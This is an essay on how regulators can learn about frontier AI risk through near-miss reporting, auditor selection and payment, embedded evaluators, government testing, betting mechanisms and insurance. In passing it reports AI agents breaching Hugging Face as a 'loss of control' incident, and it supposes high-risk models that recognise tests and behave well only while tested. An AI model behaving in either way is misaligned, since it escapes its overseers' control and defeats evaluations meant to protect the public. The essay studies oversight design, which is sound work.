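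Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to predict haven't happened, and that near misses, which could serve as substitutes, are poorly documented. Good records of near misses could greatly reduce the number of releases a regulator needs to observe. Suppose that one near miss in 100 would turn into a disaster. A disaster risk of one in a thousand per release would then produce a near miss in about one release in ten. About 30 releases without a near miss would rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence, compared with about 3,000 releases without a disaster. But this works only if developers notice and report every near miss, and if somebody knows how often near misses become disasters.

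A safe harbour from fines would do little to produce these records under current state laws. Most near misses fall below the reporting thresholds, so a developer that doesn't report them faces no fine and gains nothing from a promise of leniency. If it does report, it mainly risks lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter rules later. Suppose the expected loss from these is 3, and confidentiality and legal protection reduce it to 0.5. The developer would still do better to stay silent. If the law also required a report and fined silence 50, a 2% chance of detection would be enough to change this, because the expected fine of 1 would exceed the expected loss of 0.5 from reporting. The protection and the duty to report therefore work better together than either does alone.

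The effect of protecting developers who report also depends on what the protection covers. If plaintiffs could not use a report as evidence, reporting would be safer, but the developer would still be liable for harm that plaintiffs could prove in other ways. Excusing the harm itself would remove much of the reason to prevent it, because a careless developer could avoid liability by reporting every incident. Limiting protection to developers who act in good faith helps only if somebody can judge whether they did, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

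Jackson and colleagues also propose a trusted third party, neither government nor industry, to receive reports and share information about them. Workshop participants modeled the idea on the NASA-run Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. A similar body for AI could ease the ratchet effect by withholding developers' disclosures from the officials who set their terms.

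However, its reports would mainly help developers learn from one another's mistakes, unlike those in the release example. If the third party kept developers' names from the regulator, the regulator couldn't use the reports to decide which models needed safeguards, and the surplus of 4.2 couldn't be achieved. Aviation also has the advantage that other crew members or air traffic controllers may witness a mistake in flight. Where only the developer's own logs record what an agent did, a confidential channel would depend much more on the developer's willingness to use it.

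## Who appoints and pays the auditor

In the calculations about audits, an auditor who finds a dangerous model always reports it. But only the auditor knows what it found and how hard it looked, and if the developer hired it, it may lose a client by reporting honestly. The regulator then can't verify either the developer's report or the auditor's.

### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose an auditor has N equally valuable clients, and any client whose model it fails will leave. If it passes a high-risk model instead, a second check exposes the false pass with probability b, and the auditor then loses its licence and all its clients. It therefore loses b × N clients on average by giving a false pass, compared with one by reporting honestly, so it reports honestly when b is at least 1/N.

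If an auditor has 15 clients, the regulator needs to recheck only 7% of the auditor's passes. That share rises to a third for an auditor with three clients, and to every pass for an auditor with one. This is a problem for AI because few companies train frontier models. An auditor that specialises in these companies depends heavily on each client and has little other business to lose.

Letting developers choose their auditors does damage even if no auditor changes its report to please a client. In the release example, suppose half of auditors are strict and fail every high-risk model, while the other half are lenient and pass everything. Developers know which are which, but the regulator doesn't. If the regulator assigns auditors by lottery, half of high-risk models pass, as they did with the outside test in the first section. A pass therefore again justifies free release, and the public averages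 4.6 and developers 9.1. If developers choose, everyone with a high-risk model picks a lenient auditor and every model passes. The regulator then learns nothing from a pass, so it requires safeguards on every model and both sides get 4. Developers as a group therefore also lose by being allowed to choose.

Choosing the auditor by lottery doesn't rule out bribery. A false pass is worth 6 to the developer, so the developer could offer the auditor up to that much. If the regulator rechecks one pass in five, an auditor caught giving a false pass must lose at least 30 for the expected penalty to offset the largest bribe.

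### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and sent the results to the regulator.

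Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. So some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

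The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
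- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system so the researchers could compare the two groups.

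| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Assigned auditor, central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 28.8% | About 5.4% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The first row counts readings of individual pollutants, about seven per plant, so it isn't the share of plants that auditors wrongly cleared. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat readings showed 59% above it.

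In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The 0.21 estimate is sensitive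 to a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report whatever the plant wanted.

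The experiment supports taking the choice of auditor away from AI developers, but the repeat checks would be harder to copy. A chemist can sample the same outlet ten days later, whereas a test of an AI model is harder to repeat. Even with the same logs, two careful auditors could disagree about whether a model had tried to deceive its developer, and paying auditors for accuracy would then penalize honest disagreement. The Gujarat results also cover only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

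### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers' own employees to approve designs on its behalf, which goes further than letting companies hire their auditors. For the 737 MAX, Boeing chose and paid the employees who checked designs, analyses and test results against FAA requirements. The FAA delegated more of the work to them as certification went on, including much of the approval of MCAS, a new flight-control program.

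MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false sensor readings activated it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

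The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

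In its final report of September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. In a 2016 survey the committee obtained, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

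Delegation alone can't explain the failure, because manufacturers' employees had certified aircraft for the FAA for decades while flying became much safer. The agency had access and legal powers that AI regulators mostly lack, but it had no reliable way to learn that MCAS, a Boeing program it had treated as minor, had become more powerful. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changed MCAS, so an audit could go out of date even faster. Congress has since given the FAA a say in which employees a manufacturer may appoint to certification work.

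### Proposals for auditing frontier AI

The fullest proposal for AI is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole company, including internal models, security and how managers make safety decisions. Findings would expire automatically when their assumptions stopped being true, which addresses the problem the FAA had with MCAS.

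The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit can establish:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier AI; equals the best current practice |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
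| 3 | More, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A company that met the near-term goal could still deceive its auditor. An auditor at level 1 has to rely on what the developer chooses to provide, much like the regulator in the release example.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw accreditation. They call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work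 for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would probably gain work from such a system.

Illinois has already chosen a weaker arrangement. Its law requires yearly audits from 2027, but developers hire the auditor and the state receives only a redacted report. The state would therefore struggle to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

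Other legislators favour licensed private verifiers, known as independent verification organisations. The government sets safety goals and licenses these organisations, which compete to certify that developers meet them. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain such verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that allows the state to approve up to five verifiers. Certification under the pilot would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability.

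Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than agencies do, and that competition will keep the verifiers' standards up to date. The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. Competition improves audits only if the customer wants accuracy. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of a pollution audit below the cost of taking the readings. A government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but that threat is weakest when a verifier has few clients. If five verifiers shared ten large developers equally, each would have two, so the government would have to recheck half of their passes.

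### What METR could see after the Hugging Face breach

Without a legal right to investigate, outsiders can do so only if the developer invites them. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine what had happened. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have reported without those transcripts.

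The investigators also had access to evidence that no outsider would normally see, but not enough time to check all of it themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

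OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. An investigator that takes no fee can therefore still feel some of the pressure a paid auditor does, because it depends on developers for future invitations.

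The company also decided what the investigators would study. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, but if it is correct, the company invited the investigators to study one of 80 incidents.

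### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but, as Reuters notes, doesn't specify how the evaluations should work.

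Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

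METR received much better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

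UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is also allowed to say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. Few other evaluators have these rights. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but those inspectors work for the regulator and aren't chosen by the bank.

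OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader task. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

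Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise restricted to OpenAI's staff, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing, approves each Transluce staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

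HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes a critic who says that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before they can talk substantively. An employee with something awkward to report would probably hesitate. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make others more cautious. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,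 and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported evaluators' independence in September, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said the account given to Reuters did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

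OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own safety rules, since publishing that would give attackers little help.

Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing directly from this pilot about the models that outsiders can observe least. However, Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing what employees tell it, unless it can establish the point independently, but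 it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm. Readers can then know that evidence exists and that the company withheld it, rather than wondering whether anyone collected it.

Readers still can't tell a real secret from an excuse. In the release example, suppose a complete report always proves a model's type, but one report in five, whatever the model's type, contains a genuine secret that prevents the evidence from being published. If developers choose what to redact, all those with high-risk models will claim to have secrets. Out of 100 reports, 56 appear in full and show that their models are low-risk, while 44 appear without evidence. Of those 44 models, 30 are high-risk, so the regulator requires safeguards on all 44, and the public averages 7.36.

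An opinion piece in Financial Express proposes that an independent security expert should decide what to withhold. If the expert allowed only genuine redactions, 20 reports would lack evidence, and six of those 20 models would be high-risk. With that 30% share, the regulator would still require safeguards on all 20, so the public would again average 7.36. The expert would help more if the regulator naively trusted redacted reports. If the regulator could read every report in full, the average would rise to 8.2. But Illinois will receive only redacted audits, and Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

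| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Three visits a year | Auditor reports to plant and regulator | Regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, new system | Lottery | Central fund | Three visits a year | Auditor reports to plant and regulator | Colleges repeat 20% of readings |
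| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | That of an employee | Findings go to the FAA | FAA |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal | Company, under standard terms | Undecided | Deeper at higher assurance levels | Auditor and company, with redactions | Accredited by an "auditor of auditors" |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | What the audit reasonably needs, in an earlier version of the bill | Developer, with redactions | State sees only the redacted report |
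| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Enough to audit risk management | Verifier reports to federal overseers | Licensing authority |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | No fee reported | Six days on site | METR and Redwood, after redactions | Nobody formally |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic has discussed nonprofits using their own funds | Close to that of its risk staff | METR, with limited redactions | Nobody formally |
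| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models and tests | Transluce, except on internal-only models | Nobody formally; a board committee sees the full report |

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary agreements. METR's access at Anthropic seems deeper than the state laws require, but no law obliges Anthropic to renew it.

### Scarce expertise, trade secrets and security

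Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors, and few people can assess a frontier model. An assigned auditor might also need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem in financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A regulator could also choose at random from a short list of accredited teams.

A less skilled auditor may be worth accepting if it is honest. In the release example, an expert who passes every model leaves the public with 4, while an honest auditor who catches half of high-risk models leaves it with 4.6. The public gains from any honest auditor that catches more than five in twelve high-risk models, provided it doesn't fail low-risk models by mistake.

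Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Companies worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. Reuters reports that the safeguards under discussion include having employees watch evaluators as they work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch could discourage staff from speaking frankly. If the bar on working at two companies applied to whole organisations instead of individuals, each organisation would have only one such client, and the threat of losing a licence would deter it least. Waiting periods between jobs would protect secrets without making the organisation dependent on one company.

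Security is the strongest reason to limit what evaluators publish. Anthropic says some of its safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail could do the same. This is a reason to keep such details from the public, but not from a regulator that can store them safely. Each person with access adds some risk of theft, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. They also suggest letting AI systems summarise information too sensitive to share directly. After the Hugging Face investigation, that looks risky unless a human auditor can check at least a sample of the summaries against the originals.

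None of these objections requires the developer to choose or pay its auditor. New York already makes large developers cover the costs of the office that oversees them. The state could assign auditors, pay them from a similar levy, and hold them to confidentiality rules as strict as those the companies now write into their own contracts.

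## Other informants and money at stake

Even an independent auditor learns about a model mainly through the developer's systems and staff. A regulator has two ways to learn about risk without relying on the developer's word. It can find someone else who knows something about the model, or make the developer stake money on its claim.

### Betting one report against another

Suppose a cloud provider that runs a developer's models can roughly judge how risky each one is, and raises an alarm about 80% of high-risk models and 20% of low-risk ones. If the regulator in the release example relied on the alarm alone, the public would average 5.92.

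The regulator can do better by using the alarm to test the developer's report. It permits free release of any model reported as "low-risk", but requires the developer to accept a bet. The developer wins 2 if the cloud provider stays quiet and loses 8 if there is an alarm. An honest developer breaks even on the bet on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0). A developer that lies about a high-risk model loses 6 on average (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 8 = −6), which cancels its gain from free release. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and the public's average payoff is 8.2.

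The yardsticks for safeguard costs worked in the same way. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) gives the general result. When bidders' private information is correlated, a seller can design bets that leave the bidders no information rent. This requires each type of bidder to expect a pattern of reports from the other bidders that no mixture of the other types' expectations can match.

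As with the yardsticks, the stakes have to be higher when the cloud provider's alarms are only weakly related to a model's risk. If the provider raised an alarm about 55% of high-risk models and 45% of low-risk ones, the developer's possible gain would have to be 27 and its possible loss 33.

Collusion between the developer and the cloud provider defeats the scheme. When the provider is about to raise an alarm, the developer would pay up to 10 to stop it, because the developer would then win 2 instead of losing 8. A supplier that depends on the developer for much of its revenue is therefore a poor choice of informant.

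Shared blind spots do as much damage, even when the second party is honest. Suppose a high-risk model recognises tests and behaves well in them, so the cloud provider raises an alarm about it only 20% of the time. A developer that has seen the danger in internal use can then report "low-risk", break even on the bet and keep its gain of 6.

Agreement between two sources can also mislead a regulator. In the first section, half of high-risk models passed the outside test, and a model that passed was high-risk with probability 0.18. Passing a second, equally accurate test lowers that probability to 0.10 if the two tests make independent errors, but leaves it at 0.18 if both miss the same models.

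### Asking each expert a different question

Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two experts can reveal everything through cheap talk, without any bets, if the regulator has more than one decision to make. The regulator asks each expert only about matters on which that expert's interests agree with its own.

Suppose the regulator must decide how strict to make content filters and the security that protects model weights from theft. The developer wants filters 0.3 less strict than the regulator does, but agrees about security because a theft would hurt it too. A security contractor wants security 0.3 stricter, since it sells security, but agrees about filters. If both know the right levels, the regulator can ask the developer about security and the contractor about filters, and neither gains by lying. Even if each expert is biased about both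 settings, the regulator can ask each one about a combination of the two on which that expert and the regulator agree, unless both biases lie along the same line.

Two frontier developers that both want laxer rules would fail this condition. The experts could also make a deal. If the developer overstated the need for security by 0.15 and the contractor understated the need for filters by 0.15, each one's squared-distance loss would fall from 0.09 to 0.045, while the regulator's would rise from 0 to 0.045. Each expert would be tempted to break the deal, but companies that do business together for years may be able to enforce it.

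### Employees who could speak up

A developer's employees often know more than any outside expert, but they risk their careers by talking. State laws protect whistleblowers, but they help little if the employer can punish them in ways that are hard to prove. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies how an authority should respond to complaints it cannot verify when the accused can retaliate.

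Suppose one engineer knows that a developer is about to report a high-risk model as low-risk, which would gain the company 6. The company can't see whether the engineer has complained, but it notices any inspection. If the regulator inspects only after complaints, the company can tell from an inspection that the engineer complained. It can therefore threaten to ruin the engineer's career if there is an inspection. The engineer then stays silent, the regulator receives no complaint and doesn't inspect, and the company never has to carry out its threat.

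Suppose the regulator also inspects 25% of the companies that nobody has complained about. To keep the engineer silent, the company must punish the engineer after these inspections as well. If each punishment costs the company 20, perhaps in lost expertise and legal risk, hiding the danger is worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 20 = −0.5 on average. If the company drops the threat, the engineer complains and an inspection exposes the lie. The company therefore does better by reporting honestly. Randomly inspecting about 23% of these companies is enough, even without a fine, whereas a regulator with no informant and no fines had to audit every "low-risk" report.

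Legal protection works in this example by raising the cost of retaliation. If that cost rose from 20 to 54, the regulator could cut the random inspection rate to 10%. The regulator can also leave some complaints uninvestigated, so that an inspection reveals less about who complained.

The model also makes complaint statistics harder to interpret. A company without complaints may be safe or may have frightened its staff, and a rise in complaints after a reform may mean that employees are less afraid. At an AI company, if a regulator inspected one unpublished test, the few people who ran it could be suspected of complaining. The regulator might protect them by requesting the records of many tests at once.

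### Government tests before release

In Britain and the United States, government testers depend on developers for access to models, though not for their salaries. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI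 and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, so all five companies were taking part voluntarily. CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

In August, the White House completed a framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not published it in September, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

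Access also depends on relations between governments. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to that model (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 11 October, the US administration had reversed its request, according to the Telegraph (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

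If developers could share their models freely, a regulator might treat a refusal as a bad sign. But the American request was an innocent reason for Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, so AISI could infer little about the model from not receiving it.

The US center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An Associated Press report of November 2026, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried this could lead the center to soften its findings for the industry, while others thought it could bring more influence and money. The center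 still publishes some work on methods. On 24 November it requested comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that such testing is not independent of industry, because it relies on voluntary agreements and the center describes itself as industry's main contact in government. The testing also focuses on national security. Hatheway would prefer a network of university and nonprofit laboratories with their own computing power and stable funding.

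Government tests can still reveal a great deal. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded, the latter in just over five hours. The simulation had no human defenders, and AISI had removed the safeguards that normally stop models from helping with attacks. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A success shows that a model can do the task in the tested conditions, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, since better instructions or more time might have changed the result.

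### A fee that only a safe model should win back

A regulator can also learn from a developer's willingness to pay for a test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea with the example of a company that knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works. The company pays for the trial and can profit if the drug is approved. If the standard of evidence is too low, companies will pay for trials of drugs they know to be useless, because some will pass by luck.

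Suppose a developer pays a fee of 5 to take a test, and passing is worth 100. If 5% of unsafe models pass, a developer that knows its model is unsafe expects to earn 0.05 × 100 = 5, which only covers the fee. In general, such a developer can't expect to profit if the share of unsafe models that pass is no larger than the fee divided by the value of passing. A developer whose safe model has an 80% chance of passing expects a profit of 75. Developers must pay the fee again for each new attempt.

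The regulator needs to know how much passing the test is worth, but not how many models are unsafe. For a release worth $1 billion, a test that passes 5% of unsafe models requires a fee of $50 million. A small company with a safe model might not be able to raise that much.

A fee that deters developers who know their models are unsafe may not deter those who are unsure. With a fee of 5, a developer that thinks its model has only a 2% chance of being safe would still take the test, because it expects to win 6.5. Only about a quarter of such models that passed would be safe. With a fee of 20, a developer would apply only if it thought the chance was at least 20%. If developers' estimates were accurate, then even at that 20% limit, four in five models that passed would be safe, which is just enough for free release in the release example.

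### Which rules a bet can enforce

Singh and colleagues extend this approach to AI regulation. In their mechanism, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn for each set of test results, up to a fixed cap. The regulator designs the menu so that a provider whose model breaks the rules cannot recover its fee on average, while a provider that complies can find at least one profitable licence. This puts the burden of proof on the provider. The regulator needs only the model's answers, not its code or training data.

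One type of licence works like a series of bets. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. The provider's stake starts at its fee of 5, grows by 10% after each refusal and shrinks by 90% after each failure. If the model refuses exactly 90% of requests, the average stake stays at 5. If it refuses 80%, the provider loses an average of 10% of its stake per request. If it refuses 99%, the stake typically grows from 5 to 100 in about 42 requests. Providers can bet more or less aggressively, and the regulator caps the final payout.

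Singh and colleagues prove that a menu with both properties exists only if the forbidden test-result distributions form a closed, convex set, which statisticians call a *credal set*. Convexity here means that any random mixture of forbidden models is also forbidden.

Suppose a medical model must be at least 85% accurate for both men and women. Model A is 99% accurate for men and 75% for women, and model B is the reverse, so both break the rule. If a provider tosses a coin to choose between them for each patient, the mixture is 87% accurate for both groups and complies. Under any licence, the average payout for the mixture is halfway between the average payouts for A and B, so if those are both too low to recover the fee, the mixture's is too. The regulator must therefore admit a model that breaks the rule or exclude one that complies.

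Long lists of separate requirements usually have the same problem, even when each requirement would be enforceable alone. The regulator can either replace the list with a weighted average or also forbid all mixtures of forbidden models, which excludes some providers that comply with the list. A limit on a single average, such as the rate of harmful answers, satisfies the condition. The mechanism therefore suits simple numerical limits better than the broad safety frameworks that AI laws now require.

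The paper's experiments support the theory on a small scale:

- In a simulation with three forbidden distributions, a provider mixed them at random. A regulator that tested against each one separately granted it a profitable licence, while one that tested against all their mixtures did not.
- In a test on bird photographs, one image classifier tended to rely on the background to recognise waterbirds and another was less prone to do so. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the better classifier's licence reached the cap and the other didn't recover its fee.
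- In a simulation of a rule against unequal treatment of two groups, the regulator could deter unfair providers without listing every forbidden distribution, but the licence could also put off borderline ones.

None of these experiments involved a frontier model or a real company. The theory also assumes that providers respond rationally to expected profits and that the tests produce the same kind of behaviour as real use.

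### Insurers as regulators

Insurance gives a company other than the developer a financial stake in the model. An insurer loses money if it misjudges the developer's risk, so it has a reason to investigate.

In the release example, a high-risk model on free release causes expected damage of 30. Suppose developers must insure fully before free release. An insurer that couldn't tell the types apart would need a premium of 9 to cover its costs if every developer bought a policy. Low-risk developers would then get only 1 from free release, so they would choose safeguards, which give them 4. High-risk developers would also choose safeguards, and the surplus of 4.2 would be lost. But if the insurer could identify each developer's type at a cost of 1, a low-risk developer would pay a premium of 1 and release freely, while a high-risk developer would face a premium of 31 and choose safeguards. Insurance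 therefore solves the regulator's problem only if the insurer can tell the types apart when the regulator cannot.

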